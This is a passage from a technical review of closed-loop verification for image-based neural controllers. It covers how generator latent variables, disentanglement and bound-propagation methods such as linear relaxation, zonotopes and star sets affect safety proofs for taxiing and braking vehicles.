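| Taxiing, Katz and colleagues | 2 | Uniform, ±1 | ±0.8 | 64% |
| Braking, Cai and colleagues | 4 | Standard normal | ±0.01 | About 4 in a billion |
| Braking, Geng and colleagues | 2 | Uniform, ±0.05 | ±0.05 | 100% |
| Cart and pole, Geng and colleagues | 2 | Uniform, ±0.8 | ±0.8 | 100% |

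The two braking boxes look similar in width and are almost opposite in meaning.

A modeller could also start from a probability and derive a box that has it. This is simple for independent normal variables, because the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each variable falls within its range. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses this product to weigh boxes of latent values that a verifier has certified, and then draws latent values only from those boxes. That works for a planner, which can choose its own latent values, but not for a camera model whose latent values stand for conditions the system can't control, such as weather.

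*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) goes further and chooses the set to contain the most typical images. It uses a flow, an invertible network that turns a simple distribution into the data distribution. Under conditions built into the network, the most probable 95% of images, for example, correspond exactly to a ball around the origin of the latent space. The chosen percentage determines the ball's radius, and a verifier can use the ball as its input region.

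A GAN offers a weaker version of this. If the latent box contains 95% of the latent distribution, the images generated from it make up at least 95% of the generator's output, though they may not be the most typical ones. A flow is invertible, so it needs as many latent variables as there are pixels. For the taxiing images, this would mean 128 inputs again, the problem the generator was supposed to remove.

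### The argument over unlabelled noise

Akinwande and colleagues object that a box of noise values doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. Suppose an airport wants to know whether a proof covers taxiing with the sun 10° above the horizon. If one latent variable is the sun's height, the box's limits on that variable give the answer. If the latent variables are unlabelled, someone has to photograph the runway with the sun at that height, search the box for a $z$ that generates a similar image, and repeat this at other positions. The airport also can't derive an operating rule from such a box, such as a ban on taxiing below a certain sun angle.

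Geng and colleagues argue that because the latent variables have no physical meaning, a modeller must choose wide bounds, making the image set far larger than the set the camera produces. But the lack of physical meaning doesn't force wide bounds, as the braking box of ±0.01 shows. Modellers can set any width, and may pick a very narrow box to limit computation.

They measure how much a full-width box loosens the bounds on the safety margin, which is how far a run stays from violating its property. The gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 to 69 times as wide with the GAN as with their decoder. The ratio was largest for the cart and pole, where the gap was 0.963 with the GAN and 0.014 with the decoder. For braking, the gaps were 1.832 and 0.477. The sets of reachable states stayed wide with the GAN even when the starting cell was only 1% of the width of the full starting set, so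 shrinking the cells would not have helped much.

Two things weaken this as evidence against latent variables in general. The GANs were also trained differently from the decoder and produced less accurate images, so the latent variables may not account for the whole gap. More importantly, Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, so each state has only one correct image and all variation from $z$ is error. On a road with changing weather, some of the width would come from real variation, and a proof that left it out would give narrower bounds because it covered fewer conditions.

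The argument for unlabelled latent variables is that labels require somebody to think of a condition and record it. A generator whose only latent variable is the sun's height cannot vary wet tarmac, fresh tyre marks or a patch of new asphalt at a fixed state. Adversarial training penalises a generator for leaving out variation between images, whether or not anyone has named it.

Some theory supports this, though it comes from image classification. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a conditional variational autoencoder, also a generator with latent variables, on pairs of images in which the second is a changed version of the first. It then defines the set of allowed changes as a ball in the latent space. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) summarises the guarantee that, if the training loss is small enough, then with high probability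 every real change has a latent value inside a ball of limited radius that reproduces it to within a small error. The method needs examples of the changes but no labels for them, and the guarantee applies to changes like those in the training data.

An unlabelled generator may well have learned tyre marks and low sun, but a proof covers them only if its box includes the latent values that produce them. For taxiing, the nearest-image check gives some reason to think the box includes most of the variation in the data, which is mainly the position of the dashes. For braking, the box excludes nearly all of what the generator learned, so the proof lacks both the clear meaning of labelled latent variables and the breadth of unlabelled ones.

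Researchers can also try to interpret the latent variables after training. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) looks for directions in the latent space of existing GANs that change one recognisable feature of the image, and verifies networks along those directions. The generator can be trained without labels, and the method works on large datasets such as face photographs and chest X-rays. A vehicle's modeller could search the same way for a direction that dims the runway. Others have used this kind of search to find directions that change the orientation of cars. For a taxiing or braking vehicle, a similar direction could mean that $z$ changes the apparent state as well as the conditions.

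## Whether state and nuisance factors are really separated

A latent variable meant for lighting can also move the obstacle in the picture, and adversarial training discourages this only indirectly. What modellers want is disentanglement: the state input alone fixes the geometry of the image, and the latent variables alone fix the nuisance factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that the term has no widely accepted formal definition. For a closed-loop proof it helps to split it into three claims, because each does different damage when it fails:

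- For every $z$ in the latent box, the image $g(s,z)$ still shows the state $s$.
- A given $z$ means the same conditions at every state.
- Every pairing of a state with a latent value can occur on the real vehicle.

If the image always shows $s$ and each $z$ represents the same surroundings in every state, the generator is the camera $P$ with the surroundings set by $z$. That is, $g(s,z) = P(s, E(z))$ for some fixed function $E$ from latent values to surroundings. The claim about pairings is then that the surroundings $E(z)$ can occur together with $s$ in the real world.

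### Latent values that move the obstacle

Suppose a braking controller aims to stop 2 m short of where it perceives the obstacle, and some latent values make the obstacle look 3 m further away than it is. The proof allows these values at every step, so it must cover runs in which the car tries to stop 1 m beyond the obstacle, whatever its starting distance. The verifier then reports a possible crash from almost every starting distance, although the real camera never causes this error. A modeller might respond by retraining a good controller when the fault is in the generator.

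False alarms arise when the latent box produces wrong views in addition to the right one. A more serious problem is that the proof can miss a crash when the right view is absent. For example, if every $z$ draws an obstacle at 10 m as though it were at 9 m, the controller in the proof brakes for 9 m, and the proof does not cover how the controller reads a real image taken at 10 m.

Geng and colleagues give some evidence of how much latent variables can change an image. For the braking problem, they compared the range of each pixel over a cell only 1 cm wide in distance and 1 cm/s wide in speed. The ranges were much wider for the GAN than for their decoder without latent variables. They attribute the difference to noise in background regions that do not matter for control. One centimetre barely changes the view, so nearly all of the GAN's range must come from $z$. But we can't tell from pixel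 ranges whether the state stays fixed, because a flickering background and a shifted obstacle both widen them.

### A generator that ignores its latent variables

A generator can also keep the state perfectly fixed by drawing only one kind of picture for each state. Katz and colleagues discarded the small taxiing network because of mode collapse. It came close to doing this, since it seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes.

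The position and heading can still be right in such pictures, so this generator would do well on a test that checks only whether $z$ leaves the state unchanged. Its images would also vary less, which narrows the range of steering angles in each cell. The verifier would therefore probably have labelled more cells safe, but the proof would not have covered any view with a dash in it.

The nearest-image check exposed the problem. The collapsed network's worst match was missing large parts of a dash. The distilled network used in the proof did much better, but its worst match, from near the edge of the state range, had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The state input is supposed to prevent geometric errors like this.

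The check measures Euclidean distance between images, where a distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. The same distance can come from a faint change across the whole picture, which is probably harmless, or from a displaced edge line, which changes the apparent position. The check also searches for one latent value that gives the right picture, whereas the bounds in the proof depend on every value in the box.

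### Latent values whose meaning changes with the state

If a proof lets $z$ change freely at every step, a latent value need not mean the same thing at every distance, provided the box contains everything the generator learned. If the modeller narrows the box, a shift in meaning can leave a gap in the proof. Suppose dusk corresponds to $z = 0.5$ when the obstacle is 40 m away and to $z = 1.5$ when it is 20 m away, and the proof covers values from −1 to 1. The proof then covers only the first part of a car's approach at dusk. At 20 m the dusk image lies outside the box, and the verifier's output does not show this.

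Because of the same drift, an operating rule such as "no driving after dusk" would need a different limit on $z$ at every distance.

### Missing and impossible pairings

Suppose a modeller collects braking images over one afternoon and records the closest approaches last, after sunset. All the real images at 5 m from the obstacle are then dark, so the discriminator learns to reject bright ones at that distance, and the generator learns to produce a dark scene there for every $z$. This generator is optimal under the loss because it reproduces the training images in the right proportions. But no proof that uses it checks the controller on a bright image taken close to the obstacle, and a larger latent box doesn't help.

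The problem shows up differently when the latent variable is measured. If $z$ is the sun's height, the modeller can request a bright scene at 5 m, and the generator has to extrapolate from bright scenes further away and dark ones nearby. The proof then includes a generated image for that pairing, but there is no real image to compare it with.

The remedy is to vary the conditions independently of the state when collecting data. The taxiing data were sampled uniformly, so the dashes probably appear in every phase at every state. Akinwande and colleagues draw the sun's height at random for each simulated run, so it has no systematic link to distance. Their data may still include few sun heights close to the obstacle. Every run starts at least 5 m away, so images from nearer than that come only from runs in which the car got that close, each with a single sun height, and only 150 of the 240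 runs are used for training.

Pairings of states and latent values can also be impossible. When an aircraft turns 10° to the right, the shadows on the runway turn about 10° to the left in its camera image. If a latent variable sets the shadow angle in the image, combining every state with every latent value pairs every heading with every shadow angle. The proof must then rule out crashes in which the shadows turn independently of the aircraft.

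The problem goes away if $z$ is instead the sun's direction relative to the runway, because the generator can then compute the shadow's angle from $z$ and the heading, and far more of the pairings are possible. A generator trained without labels may learn either variable or a mixture of the two. Since false alarms are the milder outcome, a modeller who cannot get the set of images exactly right should prefer one that is too large.

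### What state labels identify

Locatello and colleagues prove that a learner cannot, in general, recover separate factors from images alone. Take $d > 1$ latent variables whose density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, so that they are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the latent range to itself such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

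$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Changing any single variable in $z$ therefore changes all the variables in $f(z)$.

With two normal variables the map can be a simple rotation. Let $z_1$ be the brightness of a scene and $z_2$ its wetness, both standard normal and independent, and define

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

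The new variables are also standard normal and independent. A generator that takes them as inputs can undo the mixing in its first layer and produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no method that uses only images can distinguish it from the original. But raising $\hat z_1$ alone makes the scene both brighter and wetter. A modeller can do the same with uniform latent variables, like those of the taxiing generator, by transforming each one into a normal variable, rotating, and transforming the results back.

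The rotation also changes which scenes a box contains. A box from −1 to 1 in the mixed variables contains the scenes with $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 1.41$. It includes a scene 1.4 units brighter than average with average wetness, but omits one that is 1 unit brighter and 1 unit wetter. A box with the same limits in the original variables omits the first scene and includes the second.

The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent, that the learner never observes the underlying factors, and that any generator is possible. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats the theorem and stresses that separation may still be possible in practice, since real images have structure that a network design could exploit. But the design has to suit the data, and one can't tell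 from the images alone whether it does.

Locatello and colleagues also tested this in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which learn to encode images as latent values and generate images from them. The models covered six methods, six strengths of regularisation, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images, such as sprites and toy cars. The seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. These were not conditional GANs, so the result is only suggestive here. But it would be unsurprising if two runs of the same training script produced taxiing generators whose latent variables had different meanings.

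Part of the theorem does not apply when training uses state labels. If training succeeded completely, the generator would match the camera's distribution of images at each state $s$, and latent values that produce an image of some other state would have probability zero. Actual training falls short of this, especially for rare latent values.

The state labels don't determine what $z$ means. The theorem applies at each state separately, so the map can even differ from state to state. Replacing $g(s,z)$ with $g(s, f_s(z))$, where each $f_s$ preserves the distribution of $z$, gives every state the same images in the same proportions and leaves the loss unchanged. For example, $f_s$ could rotate the two latent variables by 9° for each metre of crosstrack position. The rotation would reach 90° at 10 m from the centreline, so a variable that brightened the runway at the centreline would shift the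 dashes there instead. This map varies smoothly with position, so a preference for smooth functions would not exclude it. A simple network may still be unlikely to learn it, but that depends on the design and on luck.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Three recent lines of work try to give latent variables a meaning that people can state. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, study world models, networks that encode an image into latent values, predict how these change, and decode the prediction into the next image. They call such a model physically interpretable if some function $v$ turns its latent values into the physical state and the predictions agree with the physics:

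$$v(\mathrm{dyn}(z)) = \mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z))$$

A state-conditioned generator meets this condition for its state input by construction, because that input is the physical state and the proof uses the equations of motion. The remaining inputs are harder. For these, Peper and colleagues propose separate branches for physics and style, and a loss that trains each branch to respond in a specified way to a known change in the image. If someone brightens a photograph, for example, the physical values should stay the same and the style values should change predictably. This would address the claims about the state and about constant meaning, at least for changes that the modeller knows how to apply.

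Their experiments do not test the brightness example. They shift the lander in a simulated moon-landing game, shift and rotate the cart and pole, and train the latent values to shift accordingly. Predictions of the physical state improved much more for the lander than for the cart and pole.

They also claim that proofs with generators give no guarantee for the physical world because the latent states are uninterpretable. That seems to be the wrong reason. Unlabelled latent variables make it hard to say which conditions a proof covers, but labelling them would not show that the generated images match the camera's. Peper and colleagues themselves list the gap between model and world as an open problem.

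Exact state labels are easy to get from a simulator but hard to get from a real vehicle. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) uses approximate labels for training. For each image, the learner receives 50 samples from an interval whose width is a fraction $\delta$ of the variable's range. With $\delta = 5\%$ and the taxiing aircraft's 22 m range of positions, the interval would be 1.1 m wide. Its centre can differ from the true value by up to half that width. The loss pulls the physical latent values towards the average of the samples.

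In the simulations, the error in the centre is random for every label, so it averages out over many images. The error from a satellite receiver that always reads half a metre too far left would not average out. The model would learn the offset as part of the state, and a generator built on those labels would draw every view half a metre out of place.

One version of Mao and colleagues' model splits the latent vector into a physical part and a visual part. Everything outside the equations of motion, such as a moving background, ends up in the visual part without any assigned meaning. The loss checks that the physical part contains the position but not that the visual part excludes it, so a decoder could read the position from the visual part. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak between the parts when one encoder handles both. Their two-stage version first trains an image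 encoder and freezes it, then trains a second network to extract the state. With discrete latent values, this version read the state from single images most accurately. They tested it on the cart and pole, the lander and a small racing car, but not under changed visual conditions, and they do not provide a safety proof.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use "interpretable" in a different sense in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. They train a variational autoencoder with eight latent variables on driving images from CARLA and label each latent point with a control action, such as a range of steering angles. For each range, they build a convex region around the points with that label. A verifier then checks that the decoder and controller together give an action in that range for every point in the region.

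The eight variables mix position, road shape and lighting. A region for gentle left turns might contain a view from slightly right of the lane centre on a straight road and another from the centre of a mild bend. No variable gives the vehicle's state, so the equations of motion cannot be applied to them. Parameshwaran and Wang aim to compare controllers on sets of images and do not attempt a closed-loop proof.

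Their method also relies on a well-ordered latent space. They argue that any point in a region decodes to an image that calls for an action in that region's range, because it lies between points that do. This doesn't follow for a nonlinear decoder, since a point halfway between two left-turn views could decode to a straight road. For brightness and motion blur, they alter the images by known amounts and train a separate autoencoder for each change. The blurred images form recognisable clusters in the latent space, so a user can tell which kind of disturbance a region includes, but the method doesn't provide a variable that represents only blur.

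Akinwande and colleagues avoid the identification problem by supplying the sun's height as a label. They also design the network so that the latent variable mostly rescales colours and the state determines the geometry.

### A grid test

A tester can measure directly how far $z$ moves the apparent state. The tester picks states $s_i$ and latent values $z_j$, renders every combination, and has an estimator $R$ read the state from each image. For one state variable, the error splits into four parts:

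$$R(g(s_i,z_j)) - s_i = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

$m$ is the average error over the whole grid, $a_i$ is the extra error at state $s_i$ averaged over the latent values, and $b_j$ is the extra error at latent value $z_j$ averaged over the states. The remainder $c_{ij}$ measures how the effect of $z$ differs between states. On a complete grid, the mean squares of the four parts add up to the mean squared error.

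The invented readings below are for a braking generator with one latent variable.

| True distance | Read at $z=-1$ | Read at $z=0$ | Read at $z=1$ | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.5 m | 9.0 m | 9.5 m | −1.0 m |
| 20 m | 19.0 m | 20.0 m | 21.0 m | 0 m |
| 40 m | 39.5 m | 41.0 m | 42.5 m | +1.0 m |

The average error is zero, but the mean squared error is 1.44 m², of which 46% comes from the state, 46% from the latent variable and 8% from the remainder. At 20 m and 40 m, the readings include the true distance, so the proof probably covers the right view, although at 40 m it must also cover one in which the obstacle looks 2.5 m too far away. The 10 m row is more worrying because every latent value makes the obstacle look too near, so the controller in the proof brakes earlier than the real one would. The tester should therefore check that each row includes the true value as well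 as computing the split.

The estimator should not be the controller's own perception network. If that network misjudges distance in dim light, it will do so even on an image with perfect geometry, and the tester would attribute to the generator a weakness that the proof is supposed to reveal in the controller. The network may also be insensitive to a flaw in the generated images that would affect a retrained controller. The tester also has to run the estimator on real images with known states and lighting, to measure how much of the error comes from the estimator.

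The grid should extend to the corners of the latent box, where Katz and colleagues found malformed images. For taxiing, testing 11 values of each latent variable at the centre of all 16,384 cells requires about 2 million tiny images, which takes little compute. For the braking generator of Cai and colleagues, the grid should cover the training range as well as the far smaller box in the proof, where $z$ can hardly change anything. If the estimator is a network, a verifier could analyse it in place of the controller and bound the shift over the whole box, including between grid points.

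Reading the state tests only one of the three claims. To test whether $z$ has a constant meaning, the tester can measure a condition such as average brightness on the same grid and check whether a given $z$ keeps its brightness from state to state. To test the pairings and catch a collapsed generator, the tester has to compare the spread of brightness or dash visibility at each state with the spread in real images taken nearby. The disentanglement scores that Locatello and colleagues compare can't readily replace these tests, because they measure how well an encoder's output matches known factors, and a state-conditioned generator has no encoder.

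None of the verification papers discussed so far reports such a split. Katz and colleagues come close when they compare estimates from real and generated images, but they get those estimates from the control network itself and do not separate the effect of $z$ from other noise. Akinwande and colleagues plot the estimated distance or position against the true state for several generators, but they fix $z$ at the centre of its range, so the plots can show errors that depend on the state but not errors that depend on $z$.

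They may already have a suitable second network to check the generated images in the colour braking problem. The convolutional perception network in their proof has an average distance error of 0.38 m on unseen frames, and a larger attention-based network they also trained has an average error of 0.17 m. The larger network could detect half-metre shifts in the generated images, although both networks learned from the same simulated frames and may share some mistakes.

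## From a cell of states to a set of images and a range of actions

In a proof, a pass through the loop starts with one cell of states. For the taxiing aircraft, a cell is 17 cm wide in crosstrack position and 0.47° wide in heading. The verifier combines this cell with the latent box, in which each of the two latent variables runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so the generator's input is a four-dimensional box. The generator maps this box to the set of images for the whole cell, and the controller maps that set to a set of steering angles.

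The verifier carries a description of the whole set from layer to layer, and in most nonlinear steps the description has to grow a little larger than the true set. The result is a range of steering angles that contains all the true ones.

Some of this range is real, because the states in a cell differ. Even if the perception network estimated position and heading perfectly, the steering angles within one cell would span 0.74 × 0.172 + 0.44 × 0.469, or about 0.33°. The latent variables widen the range further if they change the network's estimates. The rest is over-approximation, and its size depends on how the verifier represents the sets.

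### A range for each pixel

The simplest description of an image set is a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. Suppose an image has only two pixels, which depend on one state variable $p$ and one latent variable $z$, each within 0.1 of zero:

$$x_1 = 0.5 + p + z, \qquad x_2 = 0.5 - p + z$$

A move to one side brightens one pixel and darkens the other, while increasing $z$ brightens both, as stronger sunlight might. The controller computes $u = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $2p$, so the true range of actions is −0.2 to 0.2 for every value of $z$.

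Each pixel ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges has to allow $x_1 = 0.7$ together with $x_2 = 0.3$, an image the generator can't produce because it would need $p = 0.2$. The verifier therefore computes a range of −0.4 to 0.4 for $u$, twice the true width. The true image set is a square standing on one corner, with half the area of the box that the two pixel ranges describe.

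Shrinking the cell does not solve this. With $p$ fixed at zero, the true action is zero, but the pixels still range from 0.4 to 0.6 because of the light, and the verifier still computes an action range of −0.2 to 0.2. If the light had three times the effect, with $3z$ in both formulas, the computed range for the original cell would be four times too wide.

Pixel ranges are still useful for visualising an image set. Geng and colleagues show the lowest and highest values of every pixel as two images, which reveal where in the scene the uncertainty lies. They find these values by solving two small optimisation problems per pixel, or 18,432 for a 96 by 96 image. The generator may not be able to produce either image.

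### Bounding generator and controller as one network

The loss in the two-pixel example comes from taking ranges in the middle of the calculation. If the verifier first substitutes the formulas for the pixels into $u = x_1 - x_2$, the latent variable cancels and only $2p$ remains. The verifier can then take ranges without loss at the input, where $p$ and $z$ can vary independently.

Linear relaxation does this for whole networks. The method starts at the output and works backwards. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, give the general step. Suppose the verifier already has a lower bound on the action in terms of layer $i$, $u \ge A_i x_i + c$, and each value in that layer lies between two linear functions of the layer before, $\underline a_i x_{i-1} + \underline b_i$ and $\overline a_i x_{i-1} + \overline b_i$.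 Then

$$u \;\ge\; (A_i^+ \underline a_i + A_i^- \overline a_i)\,x_{i-1} + A_i^+ \underline b_i + A_i^- \overline b_i + c$$

where $A_i^+$ keeps the positive coefficients and $A_i^-$ the negative ones. A value that pushes $u$ up needs its lower line, and a value that pushes $u$ down needs its upper line. At the input the verifier gives each variable with a positive coefficient its lowest value and each variable with a negative coefficient its highest. Weighted sums, including convolutions, pass through this substitution without any loss, so all the error comes from the nonlinear steps.

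The lines that bound a nonlinear step depend on the range of its input, which the verifier has to find first. Suppose the controller then computes $h = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, whose true range is 0 to 0.2. If the verifier finds that $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the upper line is $(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2)/2$. Substituting the pixels gives $p + 0.1$, which is at most 0.2. If the verifier instead bounds each pixel separately, it gets the looser range of −0.4 to 0.4. The upper line is then $(x_1 - x_2 + 0.4)/2$, or $p + 0.2$, and the bound is 0.3. The final substitution keeps the link between the pixels in both cases, but the looser intermediate range still gives a looser bound.

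The tightest versions therefore run a separate backward calculation for every value that feeds a nonlinear step. This takes a lot of computation when one of the layers is an image. Geng and colleagues' decoder applies a nonlinear step to each of its 9,216 pixels, limiting it to values between 0 and 1, so each pixel needs its own range. In most of their experiments, they use a mode that needs less computation. It finds the intermediate ranges by carrying linear bounds in the inputs forward through the layers, then works backwards from the action.

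According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), this kind of backward substitution gives the same bounds, under mild conditions, as solving for them with all the lines in a general linear-programming solver, and it takes much less computation. A verifier has some freedom in choosing the lines. Below a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a program can search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. Akinwande and colleagues do this before they try methods that need more computation. They also disclose a small gap in their proofs. They compute the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor, and they do not claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors inside the library that computes them.

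### Zonotopes and star sets

Katz and colleagues used a different description of the set, the zonotope. It consists of a centre plus a few fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The two-pixel image set is exactly a zonotope:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1\,\epsilon_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1\,\epsilon_2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

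Both pixels share the coefficient $\epsilon_2$, so it cancels when the controller subtracts them. Zonotopes therefore preserve links between pixels as the verifier propagates them forward through the layers. At a ReLU whose input $d$ can have either sign, the output no longer fits this form, so the verifier adds a new coefficient to cover the difference. For $d$ between −0.2 and 0.2, it writes $h = d/2 + 0.05 + 0.05\,\epsilon_3$. This allows $h$ to range from −0.1 to 0.2, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

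A single pass with zonotopes is thus no tighter than linear relaxation, and in this example it is looser. Katz and colleagues get their precision by splitting. They use a modified version of the zonotope verifier DeepZ inside a branch-and-bound search. To find the lowest steering angle for a cell, the search repeats three operations:

1. It cuts the four-dimensional input box into pieces.
2. It bounds the steering angle on each piece.
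3. It discards the pieces that cannot contain the lowest angle.

The search stops when it has located the lowest angle to within 0.0001°, a negligible error next to an action range of about a third of a degree. A second search finds the highest angle, so the whole grid takes 32,768 searches.

The search bounds the steering rule, $-0.74\hat p - 0.44\hat\theta$, rather than each estimate separately. If some latent value raises the position estimate by 0.1 m and lowers the heading estimate by 0.17°, the steering angle hardly changes. Separate ranges for the two estimates would ignore this cancellation, just as separate ranges for two pixels ignore how the pixels vary together.

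Star sets extend zonotopes by allowing linear inequalities on the coefficients. This allows exact analysis of ReLU networks, because the verifier can split the set in two wherever a ReLU's input changes sign. In the example, one star covers $p \ge 0$, where $h = 2p$, and the other covers $p \le 0$, where $h = 0$. The computed range is exactly 0 to 0.2. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of stars, so 20 such ReLUs could in principle produce about a million stars. Approximate versions keep a single star and add inequalities that enclose the ReLU's output, which makes them more like linear relaxation.

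### Losing the link between state and action

Even an exact range of actions doesn't record which action goes with which state. In the taxiing cell at the centre of the state space, positions lie within 0.086 m of zero and headings within 0.234°. If the estimates are perfect, the steering angle lies within 0.167° of zero. It is held for one second, during which the heading changes by about that angle.

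Treating heading and steering angle as separate ranges means adding the largest heading to the largest steering angle, which gives new headings of up to 0.40° either way. But the controller steers left when the aircraft points right, so the two partly cancel. Substituting the steering rule gives a new heading of $0.56\,\theta - 0.74\,p$, which stays within 0.20°. Separate ranges therefore double the width, and a smaller cell doesn't change this ratio because both widths shrink in proportion.

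Cai and colleagues count this as part of the one-step error and remove it by including the equations of motion in what the verifier bounds. They do so in two ways, and each fails on one of the two test problems.

One way to bound the next state directly is to append the equations of motion to the networks as a final layer and run α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier based on linear relaxation, on the combined network. This works for braking, where the equations are linear. For taxiing, the verifier failed because its first rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90°, where the tangent in the equations is infinite.

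The other way combines an exact star-set analysis of the networks with a linear approximation of the motion and a bound on the approximation's error. This works for taxiing. For one example cell, it reduced the number of grid cells the aircraft might reach at the next step from 18 to 13. It isn't feasible for the braking networks, which are too large and use nonlinear steps other than ReLUs.

Cai and colleagues report the total time for one-step analysis of every cell, summed across machines of different kinds. That works out to about 11 seconds per cell for taxiing, 45 seconds for braking with the convolutional networks, and 16 minutes for braking with the networks that use self-attention.

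### Multiplying state features by latent values

Networks with attention are slow to verify partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The generator that Akinwande and colleagues built for the colour braking problem also does this. Near the end of the network, a feature-wise linear modulation layer multiplies each feature $h$, which depends on the state, by a factor $\gamma$, which depends on the sun's height, and then adds a shift. The factor $\gamma$ is a linear function of the latent variable.

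A verifier can bound a product of two quantities with known ranges by the McCormick relaxation. If $\gamma$ lies between $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_U$ and $h$ between $h_L$ and $h_U$, then $(\gamma - \gamma_L)(h - h_L)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the first line below, and the other three come from the other corners of the box in the same way:

$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma h &\ge \gamma_L h + h_L \gamma - \gamma_L h_L \\
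\gamma h &\ge \gamma_U h + h_U \gamma - \gamma_U h_U \\
\gamma h &\le \gamma_U h + h_L \gamma - \gamma_U h_L \\
\gamma h &\le \gamma_L h + h_U \gamma - \gamma_L h_U
\end{aligned}$$

All four bounds are linear in $\gamma$ and $h$, so backward substitution can use them. The better of the two lower bounds differs from the true product by at most $(\gamma_U - \gamma_L)(h_U - h_L)/4$, and the same holds for the upper bounds. With $\gamma$ between −0.3 and 0.3 and $h$ between 1.0 and 1.4, the maximum error is 0.06. If a smaller cell narrows the range of $h$ to a width of 0.1, the maximum error falls to 0.015, and the proof still covers every height of the sun at once.

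Designers can avoid some operations that verifiers bound loosely, such as division by a standard deviation computed from the input. Akinwande and colleagues use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear map once training ends, instead of two related layers that perform this division.

Attention is harder to avoid because perception networks often depend on it for accuracy. In their test, a verifier given 10 GPU-hours proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional perception network of 98,000 weights. It proved 55 safe with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with the published benchmark's larger attention network, which estimates distances more than twice as accurately.

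Shi and colleagues reduce the error of products and other nonlinear steps by splitting inside the network. A ReLU needs only one cut, at zero, because it is linear on both sides. For a curve or a product, their program looks up a precomputed cutting point that makes the bounds on the two sides as tight as possible. On a network whose nonlinear steps are sine functions, this raised the share of test cases verified from 4% to 60%. They tested mainly on image classifiers, and also on a power-flow problem for electricity grids, so it is unclear how much the method would help a closed-loop proof for a vehicle. Akinwande and colleagues use this kind of splitting for the colour braking problem but do not report its effect separately.

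### Measured width and cost

Geng and colleagues compared four methods of bounding a decoder and controller, using the same starting boxes and changing only the method. They tested the methods on the cart and pole, a car that has to climb a hill, the pendulum and their version of braking. They followed each box for 20 steps and measured the width between the lower and upper bounds on the safety margin, so the widths reflect 20 passes through the networks. The table gives the average width and the average time per box, and widths are comparable only within a row.

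| Test problem | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation, cheaper mode | Linear relaxation, fully backward | Approximate star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.695 (0.07 s) | 0.013 (0.8 s) | 0.010 (53 s) | 0.010 (894 s) |
| Hill climbing | 0.315 (0.08 s) | 0.171 (1.1 s) | 0.143 (71 s) | 0.161 (767 s) |
| Pendulum | 1.533 (0.10 s) | 0.847 (1.1 s) | 0.545 (74 s) | 0.571 (373 s) |
| Braking | 1.960 (0.13 s) | 0.624 (1.9 s) | 0.231 (98 s) | 0.205 (149 s) |

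Interval bounds, which keep one range per neuron, are very fast but up to 53 times as wide as those from the faster form of linear relaxation. The fully backward form takes 53 to 70 times as long as the faster form, and it narrows the braking result by a factor of 2.7 but hardly changes the cart-and-pole result. Approximate star sets are the slowest method on every problem, yet on two problems they give looser bounds than the fully backward form.

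Interval bounds are fast but loose, and using many more, smaller cells did not make up for the looseness. On the pendulum and the cart and pole, they certified none of the starting states, even after 132,689 calls on the cart and pole. On the hill-climbing problem, they left 27% of the states undecided after 29,125 calls, while linear relaxation left under 1% undecided after 3,837. At every layer, the interval method discards information about which pixels move together, and no amount of cutting into smaller cells recovers it, as in the two-pixel example.

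Geng and colleagues also measured how much of the excess width comes from bounding the decoder and controller and how much from the equations of motion. For each starting box, they compared three widths: $W_{\text{true}}$ from 4,096 simulated runs, $W_{\text{dyn}}$ from a calculation that uses the sampled range of actions at each step, so that only the motion adds error, and $W_{\text{lin}}$ from the full calculation with linear relaxation. The share due to the two networks is

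$$\eta = \frac{W_{\text{lin}} - W_{\text{dyn}}}{W_{\text{lin}} - W_{\text{true}}}$$

On boxes 1% as wide as the full starting set in each variable, this share was between 36% and 62%, depending on the problem. On boxes 10% as wide, it was between 83% and 96%. For hill climbing, however, the share was 92% at a width of 3% and 89% at 10%, and for braking it was 84% at both. Each figure averages only three or four boxes, and at the smallest width the standard deviations run from 10 to 35 percentage points.

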